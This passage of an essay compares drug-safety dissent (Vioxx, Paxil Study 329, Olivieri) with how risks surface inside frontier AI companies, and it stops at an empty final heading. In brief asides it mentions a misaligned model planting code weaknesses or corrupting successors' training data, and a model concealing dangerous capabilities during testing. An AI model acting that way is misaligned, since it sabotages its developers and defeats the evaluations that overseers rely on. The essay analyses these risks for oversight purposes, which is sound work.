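# What pharmaceutical safety dissent reveals about surfacing AI risks from inside labs

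## How drugs and AI models are cleared for release, and who can object

Pharmaceutical safety dissent occurs when people inside drug companies or drug regulators disagree with their institution's judgement about a medicine's dangers. The dissenter may be a company chemist, a hospital doctor who runs a trial under contract or a government statistician who reads the results. They often see evidence of harm before prescribing doctors and patients do. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ people in a similar position, who test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour that outsiders have little chance to examine. How far the drug industry's experience applies to AI companies depends on who holds the evidence in each field and who decides what to do about it.

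### From the first trials to approval

A company tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to test it on people. According to the FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities*, agency staff then assess whether a human trial is reasonably safe and whether it will yield the data needed for a later decision. Trials proceed in phases of increasing size. The FDA says Phase 3, the last before approval, involves 300 to 3,000 participants, lasts one to four years, and provides most of the safety data.

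The company pays for these trials. The doctors who run them, known as investigators, usually work at hospitals and universities under contract, and each sees only their own patients. In a blinded trial, they do not know who takes the drug and who takes a placebo. A data monitoring committee, an outside panel that can recommend stopping the trial, sees the results for each group of patients while the trial runs. The company's scientists normally analyse the full data only when it ends. The company decides whether to continue, stop or apply for approval. An investigator can complain to the company or leave the trial, and a company scientist can object to a manager, but neither has a vote on the application.

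According to the FDA's *Step 4*, a company applying for drug approval must give the agency reports on all its studies, data and analyses. On the agency's team of staff scientists, a medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, and a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. The statistician runs new analyses and does not have to trust the company's. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for signs of fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. The team has 6 to 10 months to review a complete application. It recommends approval or rejection, and a senior official decides. If the data leave questions open, the agency may first consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who debate the drug and vote on it in public. The agency does not have to follow their vote.

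That senior official's rank depends on how new the drug is. The FDA's delegation order *New Drug Applications, Abbreviated New Drug Applications, and their Supplements* (2026) reserves decisions on drugs with a wholly new active ingredient for directors and deputies at the level of an office or above. Most of them work in the Office of New Drugs, which handles approvals within the agency's drug centre. The order also lists the heads of the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology (the safety office), which monitors medicines for harm, but they can decide only on drugs under their jurisdiction.

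A reviewer who thinks the proposed decision is wrong can record that view in the file and take the dispute to more senior managers. The FDA drug centre's policy on such disputes, *Equal Voice* (2025), requires decision-makers to explain why if they reject a scientific discipline's view, and requires managers to protect dissenters from retaliation. The policy aims for "alignment", meaning that staff support a decision because the decision-maker has weighed their views, even if they would have decided otherwise. The company has a separate right to appeal against the decision.

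### After approval

The FDA's *Step 5* acknowledges that complete safety information is impossible when a drug is approved. After approval, the agency keeps collecting reports of problems and can add cautions to the label. Its safety office does much of this work. The office's staff also help analyze the safety of drugs that are not yet on sale, but they focus mainly on the years when a drug is in mass use.

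The FDA's manual for this period, *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)* (2020), describes how staff handle a safety signal, which is evidence that suggests a product may cause a harm but is not yet strong enough to prove it. Any member of the drug centre's staff can open a file on a new signal. That person then has about 45 days to decide, alone or with colleagues, whether the signal warrants a full evaluation, and can close it by giving a reason in two or three sentences. If the signal goes forward, a team from the relevant disciplines studies it for up to 12 months, or 6 if the risk looks important. The team then recommends classifying the risk as identified (there is adequate evidence for it), refuted (a link to the drug is unlikely) or indeterminate.

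One official then makes the final decision. Under the 2020 manual, that official is a director or deputy in the Office of New Drugs for an ordinary prescription drug. The FDA's safety office makes the final decision only on brand names that people might confuse. Yet in its report for 2023, the office said its staff had identified or led the evaluation of about 80% of 206 new signals.

The office that approved a drug also decides whether to restrict it, because that decision has to weigh benefits against harms and the approving office knows the benefits best. This means that the same office, sometimes the same people, must judge evidence that their earlier approval was a mistake. The safety office has no such stake, but it cannot impose its view.

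### The path of a frontier model

AI models have no equivalent of the drug application. The company trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to shape its behaviour. Its staff start using the model well before the public can. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes models that write code inside the companies, assist with AI research, generate training data and help to evaluate other models. Anthropic's staff used the company's Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, after a 24-hour period of testing for misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with its developers' intentions).

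Internal use also carries risks, since a misaligned or compromised model with access to a company's systems could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successors' training data. So the first decision to expose anyone to the model, which the company makes, comes early. In drug development, it would fall somewhere between animal tests and Phase 3.

Before release, company teams test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published rules on whether it may train a model further, use it or release it. External evaluators sometimes take part. Charnock and colleagues report that a researcher from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. They also note that a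 single METR assessment covered the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their strongest in-house models. The companies agreed to these arrangements, and the evaluators' role is advisory. The company normally publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, when it releases the model.

In most cases the company makes the release decision. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but does not directly require them to let a third party evaluate the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%, and the best, Anthropic, scored 34%. The frameworks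 mostly left unclear who had the final decision or a veto, so an employee who wanted to object could not have learned from most of them whom to persuade. The median score was zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores rate only the documents, and a company may do more in practice than it has promised.

The people who can object to an AI model's release are therefore mostly employees. Some companies have given them a channel for this, such as OpenAI, which publishes a policy on how staff can raise concerns. External evaluators can also object, but only on the basis of what the company has shown them. AI has no equivalent of the drug reviewer, who works outside the company, holds all the data, and has the job of recommending for or against approval. The nearest counterpart is a safety tester employed by the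 company that makes the model.

AI developers' claims are also harder to check than drug companies' claims. The FDA can send an inspector to a hospital to compare its records with what the drug company reported. Charnock and colleagues propose regular reports from AI developers, but concede that outsiders can hardly confirm what a developer discloses without access to its internal models and systems. Test results also become less relevant over time, because a company may retrain and redeploy an internal model many times within a few months, while an approved pill stays the same.

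### Why early warnings are ambiguous

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug and 3,000 take a placebo, and 12 people in the drug group and 6 in the placebo group have heart attacks. If the drug has no effect on the heart, at least 12 of the 18 cases would still fall in the drug group by chance about one time in eight. If the difference is real, the drug causes two extra heart attacks per 1,000 users, or 20,000 among 10 million. Equally careful scientists could disagree about whether these figures call for a warning or a bigger trial.

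Some harms are easier to attribute to a drug than others. Severe liver injury so rarely occurs spontaneously that a few well-documented cases are cause for concern even without a comparison group, according to the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005). Detecting an increase in sudden deaths among heart patients requires a control group, because many of those patients would have died anyway.

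Once a drug is on sale there is usually no such group, and new sources of error appear. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, describe several. Doctors tend to give antidepressants to people with more severe depression, who already have a higher risk of suicide, so the drug can be wrongly blamed for the effects of the illness. A side effect such as swollen legs can also lead doctors to examine patients more closely for heart failure and find more of it. Other errors hide harms. Doctors and patients fail to report many adverse events, and most trials are too small to detect rare harms because they were sized to measure benefit.

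A trial that finds no cases at all seems to escape these difficulties, but it proves less than most people expect. Let *p* be the true probability that a patient suffers a certain harm. The chance that none of *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, set that chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*. The solution, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives in general form, is

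*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For samples above about 30, this is very close to 3/*n*, the "rule of three". With no cases among 3,000 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which would mean up to 10,000 cases among 10 million users. That figure is an upper bound, and the true number may well be zero. But *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out that "no serious adverse effects were seen" is not evidence of harmlessness until one knows how many patients the researchers studied, for how long and how thoroughly they looked.

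Many drugs reach the market after being tested in fewer patients than that. For long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, the FDA generally recommends that 1,500 people take the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 who take it for six months and 100 who take it for a year. If none of the 1,500 suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. If the harm takes a year to develop, only the 100 people who took the drug that long count, and the rate could be as high as about 3 in 100. The agency asks for more patients in some cases, such as when animal studies raise a specific concern, and accepts fewer when the disease is deadly and has no good treatment.

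By the same arithmetic, an AI model that gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 independent test runs could still fail on 1 in 1,000 requests. In both fields, the bound holds only if the test resembles real use. Drug trials sometimes exclude the very old and people who take other medicines. Tests of AI models depart further from real use, because a malicious user searches for requests that produce dangerous answers rather than choosing requests at random. A model may also conceal a dangerous capability during tests, which Stelling and colleagues list among the special difficulties of AI risk management. A bad result can mislead too, because an artificial test may provoke behaviour that ordinary use never would.

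### Disagreement, override and suppression

Because the evidence is so often uncertain, a dispute about safety is not in itself a sign of misconduct. Three situations look alike to outsiders but call for different responses.

Two reviewers disagree honestly about the trial with 12 heart attacks in one group and 6 in the other. The medical officer knows that the drug raises blood pressure and wants a warning on the label. The statistician thinks the difference is probably due to chance. Both have all the data, and both write down their reasons.

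An objection is overridden when the person with authority to decide hears it and decides against it. For example, a tester at an AI company finds that a new model gave useful help with a cyberattack in 4 of 500 attempts, and recommends a delay. The executive in charge reads the report, questions the tester, orders an extra filter and releases the model on schedule, with a written explanation.

In an example of suppression, an analyst at a drug company counts nine cases of liver damage and drafts a memo for the regulator. Her manager tells her to hold it until after the approval decision. The regulator's reviewers never learn of the nine cases, so they cannot disagree with her or overrule her.

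In suppression, unlike the other two, the concern doesn't reach the people who need it to make the decision. Silence or delay can keep it from them, and so can fear among staff who have seen a colleague lose a job over an earlier warning. A dispute can also change from one kind to another. If the executive in the second example then removed the tester's result from the system card, or forbade her to mention it to the board, the override would become suppression.

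Overruling a dissenter can be the right decision. The FDA has a formal category for refuted risks because some suspicions do not survive a full evaluation. Acting on a false alarm can also harm patients, who go without a drug that would have helped them. Hammad and colleagues, who work for drug companies and have an interest in the point, repeat a caution that excessive demands for more data can reduce the health gains from drug research. The outcome alone does not show whether an official judged well, since a drug may prove harmful after an official overrules a weak warning for good reasons, or prove safe after an official ignores a strong one. An override should be judged by whether the reasons for it were sound on the evidence available at the time, so it matters that someone wrote them down. Suppressing a concern fails that test even when the concern turns out to be groundless, because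 the people responsible for the decision never had the chance to evaluate it.

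## How companies interpreted and withheld their own safety findings

A drug company sees its trial results before anyone else, and its scientists write the first interpretation of them. The company may withhold a bad result, or report it with an explanation that makes it look harmless. Critics accuse Merck of doing both with Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller it sold from 1999 to 2004. The case is unusually well documented because patients later sued and their lawyers obtained the company's internal emails.

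### Early worries at Merck

Older painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen can cause ulcers and bleeding in the stomach. They block two enzymes: COX-1, which helps protect the stomach lining, and COX-2, which drives inflammation. Merck designed Vioxx to block only COX-2.

The two enzymes also have opposite effects on blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, use COX-1 to make a substance that promotes clotting, while COX-2 helps make one that restrains it. A drug that blocks only COX-2 might therefore cause clots that lead to heart attacks and strokes. In its own account, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), Merck acknowledges that researchers had raised this possibility before the drug's approval, and says it gave the FDA the underlying laboratory data in 1998.

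Some Merck employees had worried even earlier. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021), which is strongly critical of Merck, quotes emails from 1996 about a "substantial chance" of more heart attacks on Vioxx. In February 1997 Merck scientists discussed whether patients in a future trial could take low-dose aspirin, which prevents clots. Briggs Morrison warned that without aspirin "you will get more thrombotic events [those caused by clots] and kill the drug". Alise Reicin suggested excluding patients with heart disease, so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident".

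Merck gives a different reason for excluding aspirin from its main stomach-safety trial. It says aspirin also damages the stomach and would have made the comparison less clear. This is scientifically sound, but it does not explain Reicin's remark.

The trials that supported approval did not confirm the fear. Among their roughly 5,400 arthritis patients, clot-related events were 0.92 times as common on Vioxx as on older painkillers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 1.67, so the trials did not rule out a moderate increase. In 1998 Merck appointed panels of outside specialists to judge every suspected clot in its later trials. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999.

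### The VIGOR trial and the emails of March 2000

By then Merck had begun VIGOR, a trial meant to prove that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen*, randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. The Vioxx dose, 50 mg a day, was twice the highest recommended for long-term use. Ulcers, bleeds and similar events occurred at a rate of 2.1 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 4.5 on naproxen. (A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.)

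The cardiovascular results, however, favored naproxen. Merck counted confirmed clot-related events in 45 of 4,047 patients on Vioxx and 19 of 4,029 on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.38. Edward Scolnick, who ran Merck's research laboratories, wrote to colleagues on 9 March 2000 that the events "are clearly there" and were "mechanism based as we worried it was". He meant that the drug caused harm the same way it worked, by blocking COX-2. Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005) describes an April email in which Scolnick admitted to "minor agony" over his fears.

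Merck settled on a different explanation, that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, rather than Vioxx causing them. According to Berman, on 13 March Reicin sent Scolnick the only study she could find on whether a painkiller of naproxen's type protects the heart, and it was about a different drug, flurbiprofen.

Scolnick, Merck's most senior scientist, still had doubts, but he did not press them outside the company. On 31 January 2001 he told Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, that it was "impossible" to prove that naproxen accounted for the whole difference. Eight days later, after Merck had defended Vioxx before an FDA advisory committee, he congratulated his staff, who promoted the naproxen explanation: "You were FANTASTIC."

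Morrison objected too, and in August 2001 called Merck's reading of its pooled trial data "wishful thinking, not a critical interpretation of the data". That October the journal *Circulation* published a pooled analysis that found no excess of clots on Vioxx. Five of its seven authors worked for Merck. California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial* describes a dispute over the death of a 73-year-old woman in another trial. A senior scientist thought that Vioxx had probably killed her. Reicin repeatedly asked for that conclusion to be changed "so that we don't raise concerns", and Merck reported the cause of death to the FDA as unknown.

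### Three missing heart attacks

The published VIGOR paper gave heart attacks only as percentages. It also turned the comparison round, reporting a lower risk with naproxen (relative risk 0.2) where it could have reported a higher risk with Vioxx. And it left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx. Five years later the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the paper, publicly questioned its data on heart risks. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, printed the underlying numbers:

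| | Vioxx: heart attacks / patient-years | Naproxen: heart attacks / patient-years | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three cases | 17 / 2,315 | 4 / 2,316 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| With the three cases | 20 / 2,698 | 4 / 2,699 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |

To find the relative risk, divide the rate on Vioxx by the rate on naproxen:

(17 / 2,315) ÷ (4 / 2,316) = 4.25

(20 / 2,698) ÷ (4 / 2,699) = 5.00

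The second row covers a longer period, because the paper counted heart attacks only up to a date before the trial ended. The extra weeks added 383 patient-years to each group, with three heart attacks on Vioxx and none on naproxen. The rate on Vioxx hardly changed (from 7.3 to 7.4 per 1,000 patient-years), and the relative risk rose mainly because the rate on naproxen fell. The paper gave the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx, which rounds to 0.2 with or without the three omitted heart attacks (4/17 is 0.24 and 4/20 is 0.20).

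The three missing heart attacks mattered more to the paper's suggestion that only patients who already had a medical reason to take aspirin were at risk. That small group had eight heart attacks, all on Vioxx. Among everyone else, the published data showed nine on Vioxx and four on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.25. All three missing cases were in this larger group, and adding them raised the Vioxx count to 12 and the relative risk to 3.00. Curfman and colleagues called the paper's distinction between the groups misleading. The full data made the reassurance about the larger group much weaker but did not prove a danger to these patients, because the corrected confidence interval, 0.91 to 12.78, still includes the possibility of no effect.

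A memo that surfaced in the lawsuits showed that at least two of the authors knew of the three cases by 5 July 2000, four and a half months before publication. The editors also learned from a computer disk that someone had deleted cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before it was submitted.

According to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the outside investigators, defended the paper in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said that the trial's monitoring committee had chosen the date, that the deleted table contained no data, and that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are "essentially the same". He added that investigators outside Merck learned of the extra cases only six months after publication.

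VIGOR's researchers kept counting stomach events, where Vioxx did well, after they had stopped counting heart attacks, where it did badly. The journal's editors called this an "untenable feature of trial design", as quoted in CMAJ. Fixing a cut-off in advance is normally good practice, because it stops researchers from choosing the date that suits them. But even if one accepts the heart attack cut-off, the paper could have mentioned the later cases in a sentence.

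Merck did not hide the three cases from the FDA. The journal's editors first heard of them in 2001, when the FDA published updated data, and assumed until 2005 that the cases had come too late to be included in the paper. Doctors who relied on the journal were worse informed. Berman reports that the journal sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck.

### The evidence for the naproxen explanation

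Some evidence supported Merck's position. In a laboratory comparison of several painkillers, only naproxen suppressed platelet clotting almost completely throughout the time between doses, much as aspirin does. Ibuprofen's effect wore off before the next dose. Flurbiprofen, the drug in Reicin's study, had reduced heart attacks by 71% in a trial of 464 heart patients.

The company was also running two trials comparing Vioxx with a placebo in elderly people with memory problems or early Alzheimer's disease. It examined their results as soon as it saw the results of VIGOR, and sent the FDA a preliminary analysis in June 2000. By September the relative risk of a clot-related event on Vioxx was 0.85, with an interval of 0.53 to 1.35. If Vioxx more than doubled the risk, these trials should probably have shown it, although they used only half the dose used in VIGOR.

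For naproxen to account for the whole difference, it would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, but aspirin prevented only about 30% in trials Berman cites. If naproxen did as well as aspirin, patients on no drug would have had about 5.7 heart attacks in VIGOR (4 ÷ 0.7), and Vioxx would still have multiplied the risk by 3.5. The three missing cases mattered because, with the same correction, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 14 with them and from 0.97 to 12 without them, which just allows for no effect. These figures are rough because the naproxen group had only four heart attacks.

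The explanation hardly mattered to a patient choosing between the two drugs. For every 1,000 patients treated for a year in VIGOR, those on Vioxx had about eight fewer serious stomach complications and about six more heart attacks than those on naproxen. An FDA medical officer, Shari Targum, concluded in February 2001 that on cardiovascular grounds naproxen "would be the preferred drug" and noted that no placebo-controlled trial supported Merck's theory.

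VIGOR's findings took almost two years to reach the label. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), Merck sent them to the FDA in June 2000, the advisory committee met in February 2001, and the label changed on 11 April 2002. In the meantime Merck fought the proposed wording. Scolnick called it "ugly cubed" and the regulators "bastards", language he later said he regretted. The new text appeared under "precautions", a less prominent heading than "warnings".

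### The trial that could have settled it

VIGOR could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks or naproxen lowered it, because no one in the trial took a placebo. In 2000, Merck discussed a large placebo-controlled trial that would count heart attacks and could have settled the question. According to Berman, staff feared that it would send the wrong signal about the company's confidence in Vioxx, and saw no "compelling marketing need" for it.

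In early 2002, Merck came close to testing Vioxx's cardiovascular safety in a trial of 20,000 patients with acute heart disease, according to California Healthline's *New Documents Raise Questions About Merck's Knowledge of Vioxx Risk*. It had a 70-page protocol and had approached outside researchers, but its executives cancelled the trial in mid-March, days before the researchers were due to submit the plan to the FDA. Merck said that these high-risk patients were the wrong group to study, and denied that the cancellation was linked to the label negotiations then drawing to a close. The trial was expected to produce data by March 2004, about two years after its planned start. If Merck had started a trial when it first discussed the idea, the same timetable could have given an answer in 2002.

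Merck chose the cheaper route of combining heart data from three placebo-controlled trials that tested Vioxx against colon polyps and cancer, with more than 25,000 patients in total. This also had an ethical advantage, since doctors cannot leave people with painful arthritis on a placebo for years. But the company did not complete the plan until October 2002, and the largest trial did not begin until 2003.

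A further hint appeared that year in the final Alzheimer's data. The overall risk was the same on Vioxx as on placebo (relative risk 1.01), but it was lower on Vioxx in the first 18 months and higher afterwards. Merck saw no such pattern in its pooled data and attributed the change to chance. More patients had also died while taking Vioxx than while taking placebo (36 against 19), though the company found no single type of death that would explain the difference. KFF Health News' *2002 Study Submitted to FDA Showed Possible Heart Risks Related To Vioxx* reports that the FDA had examined earlier figures from these trials and also found no link to heart problems.

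*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports results from the polyp trial, APPROVe, in which 1,287 patients were given 25 mg of Vioxx a day and 1,299 a placebo, for a planned three years. Clot-related events occurred in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11). There were 21 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 9 in the placebo group, and ten people died in each group. Naproxen could not explain this result, because nobody in the comparison group took it. The trial's outside safety board and its steering committee recommended stopping about two months early, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004. By then, David Graham, an FDA scientist, had found a raised risk in patient records.

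The APPROVe paper presented the result favourably by stating that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction in 2006, and the journal's statistical adviser concluded that the data did not show shorter courses to be safe.

Whether Merck's managers acted dishonestly remains in dispute. A law firm hired by a committee of Merck's board investigated for 20 months and reported in 2006 that senior managers had acted with integrity. The investigators found "no basis" for the claim that officials had knowingly put patients at risk to protect profits, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*. But they criticised public statements that played down the danger. An outside lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* dismissed the verdict as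 the predictable conclusion of Merck's own counsel.

The record supports a narrower charge than a cover-up. Merck gave the regulator the main data within months, and its theory was not absurd in 2000. But Merck presented this guess as probably true, and for more than two years it put off the work that would have tested the theory.

### Paroxetine and the trials nobody saw

A company can also leave unwelcome trial results unpublished. In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, which later merged into GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil or Seroxat) on depressed adolescents. In Study 329, 275 of them took paroxetine, a placebo or an older antidepressant for eight weeks. Paroxetine did no better than the placebo on either of the main measures the researchers had chosen in advance. It also showed no benefit in another trial, Study 377.

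An internal memo from October 1998 gave the company's aim as to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" to limit commercial damage. It advised against telling regulators that the drug had failed to show efficacy, because doing so would be "commercially unacceptable". The Canadian Medical Association's journal revealed the memo in 2004. GSK replied that the memo did not reflect the facts, that it had met all its obligations to report safety data to regulators, and that it had shared results with doctors at conferences and in print.

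The published record available to doctors was still lopsided. Study 377 did not appear in a journal until 2006, while Study 329 appeared in 2001, in a paper by Martin Keller and colleagues, who called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents. They relied on additional measures of depression on which the drug had done better. They later said that the academic authors, not the company, had added these measures, and had done so before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug.

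In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues published *Restoring Study 329*, a reanalysis based on the original protocol and individual patient records. Scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Le Noury's team counted 11 patients with suicidal or self-harming behaviour among the 93 on paroxetine, more than twice as many as the 2001 paper had reported. The company had classified some of these cases as "emotional lability", a term that few readers would take to mean a suicide attempt. Several members of the team were long-standing critics of the industry, but other researchers could check their count against the records, which readers of the 2001 paper could not do. Trials like Study 329 helped persuade journals and lawmakers to require companies to register trials before starting them.

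### Disputed omissions at AI companies

The clearest recent parallel at a frontier AI developer comes from Meta's virtual reality research. On 9 September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on dangers to children who used its headsets. They said company lawyers had screened, altered and sometimes blocked studies of sensitive subjects. *The Washington Post* reported Sattizahn's account of an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager had ordered the recording and written notes destroyed.

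Meta called the allegations nonsense and said they were based on a few selected documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety and well-being, since the start of 2022, but that number does not show whether lawyers blocked others. Meta also said that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That might justify erasing a recording, but it is a weaker reason for keeping no anonymous note of what the family said. If the researchers' account is right, the loss is harder to repair than Merck's omissions, because a court cannot recover deleted interviews.

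Disputes about AI models have mostly concerned safety reports that were late or lacked detail. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card (Google's term for a system card) about three weeks later. Outside experts complained that the card said too little for them to judge the model's risks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international commitment to openness about safety testing. Google denied this and said that outside testers had examined the model. Unlike the FDA with VIGOR, no regulator held fuller data on Gemini, so the critics could not tell whether the card left out a bad result.

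Company staff can know more, but their claims are hard to confirm. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders with concerns, summarised 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026. In one, OpenAI allegedly suppressed internal research on AI's negative economic effects while publishing more flattering work. In another, Meta allegedly submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public benchmark instead of the one it had released. AIWI relied on public reports and did not ask the companies for their side. Neither allegation involves a dangerous ability missing from a system card. But the benchmark case resembles VIGOR's inverted risk figure, because a genuine score could still mislead readers about the product they were using.

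## Contracts that kept researchers silent

Merck could control how VIGOR was reported because it held the data and employed many of the people who analysed them. When an outside scientist has the results, a company that wants the same control usually relies on a confidentiality clause in the research contract.

### How a confidentiality clause works

A company that sponsors a study signs a contract with the researcher and usually with her university or hospital. The contract determines who owns the data. If the company owns it, the researcher may need permission to use results she collected herself.

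The contract also specifies who must approve publication. A mild clause gives the company 30 or 60 days to read a draft, point out errors and file patents, and then the researcher may publish. A strict clause requires the company's written consent and sets no deadline, so the company can block a paper by not answering.

A researcher who publishes anyway risks a lawsuit for breach of contract, in which the company can claim its lost sales as damages. For a successful drug, these could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. She might persuade a court that public health outweighs the contract, but she would have to pay lawyers, perhaps for years, to find out. A threatening letter is therefore often enough to stop a researcher from publishing.

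A researcher's university may not help her. Its lawyers represent the university, which may have signed the same contract and could be sued too. The university may also hope for more money from the company. Even without a contract, a company can pressure a scientist through his superiors, as SmithKline Beecham did with John Buse over the diabetes drug Avandia.

### Betty Dong's thyroid study

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which made the thyroid hormone Synthroid, hired Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare the drug with three cheaper versions. Flint expected Synthroid to prove better. The contract barred Dong from publishing or releasing the data without the company's written consent.

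Dong's team tested the four products on 22 women with underactive thyroids, who took each one for six weeks. By the end of 1990 the results showed that all four produced hormone levels close enough to meet the FDA's standard for interchangeable drugs. Boots, which had taken over Flint, stood to lose much of its share of a market worth about $600 million a year.

Boots complained to the university about how Dong had selected patients, how she had checked that they took their pills, and how she had analysed the results. The university investigated and found only minor problems. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) accepted her paper and planned to print it in January 1995. Boots then threatened to sue, and the university's lawyers told the researchers they would have to defend themselves. Dong withdrew the paper shortly before publication.

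Boots was selling its drug business to the German company BASF at the time and completed the sale that spring for about $1.4 billion. Boots scientists published a critique of the study, but readers could not compare it with the original.

*The Wall Street Journal* exposed the affair in April 1996. Under pressure from the press and the FDA, the new owner consented to publication, and JAMA published the paper in April 1997, more than six years after Dong had finished the work. Her team estimated that switching to the cheaper products could save Americans $356 million a year. In 1999 the company agreed to pay 37 states about $42 million to settle related claims.

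Dong's findings were more about money than safety, since no one suggested that Synthroid was unsafe. Boots may also have had fair scientific objections to a study of 22 people. It could have raised them in the journal's letters page after publication, but the clause meant it didn't have to.

### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

Olivieri's case did concern a danger to patients. People with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, need regular transfusions, which leave excess iron in the body that can severely damage the heart and liver. In the 1990s the standard treatment for removing the iron, deferoxamine, had to be pumped under the skin for 8 to 12 hours on most nights, and many patients stopped using it. Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a pill that also removed iron, and had published encouraging early results.

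The Canadian company Apotex sponsored her trials. Her 1993 contract for the main one let Apotex control the release of data until a year after the trial ended. A 1995 contract for a second trial had no such clause.

In 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data. She took the matter to the hospital's research ethics board, which told her to inform the participants. In May Apotex ended both trials and warned her that it would take legal action if she disclosed her findings. She told her patients and regulators anyway. Early in 1997 she identified what she thought was a second danger, scarring of the liver.

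The hospital and the University of Toronto gave Olivieri little effective support. The university was then discussing a donation from Apotex, expected to be about $20 million, for a new research building. A review the hospital commissioned in 1998 criticised her for failing to report the liver risk properly. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as head of her programme, though it soon reversed the decision. A colleague sent anonymous letters attacking her until DNA evidence identified him.

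Two inquiries cleared Nancy Olivieri in late 2001. A panel commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers found that the earlier review had relied on incorrect testimony, and that the hospital and university had failed to defend her. Ontario's medical regulator examined the hospital's complaints and found no misconduct. She settled with the hospital and university in 2002, but her litigation with Apotex went on for years.

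The inquiries judged her conduct but left open whether she was right about the drug. Her 1998 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that 7 of 18 patients on deferiprone still had enough iron in the liver to put their hearts at risk. Scarring had worsened in 5 of 14 patients on deferiprone and in none of 12 on deferoxamine. This was a serious signal, though based on only five patients. If the drugs were equally safe for the liver, all five cases would fall in the deferiprone group by chance about 3% of the time.

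Later studies did not confirm the scarring. A study funded by Apotex compared liver samples taken from 56 patients about three years apart and found no progression. Other research suggested that deferiprone clears iron from the heart better than deferoxamine. In an Italian study of more than 500 patients, all 52 heart complications, ten of them fatal, occurred while patients were on deferoxamine. Doctors had chosen which patients to switch, so the groups may have differed from the start. The European Union approved deferiprone in 1999 and the FDA in 2011, for patients whose existing treatment was inadequate. The boxed warning on the US label is about a loss of infection-fighting white blood cells, not liver scarring.

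Apotex could reasonably argue on scientific grounds that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, but it had no good case for silence. Patients taking the experimental drug had to decide whether to continue, and they needed to know that their doctor thought it was failing.

### The Trasylol study

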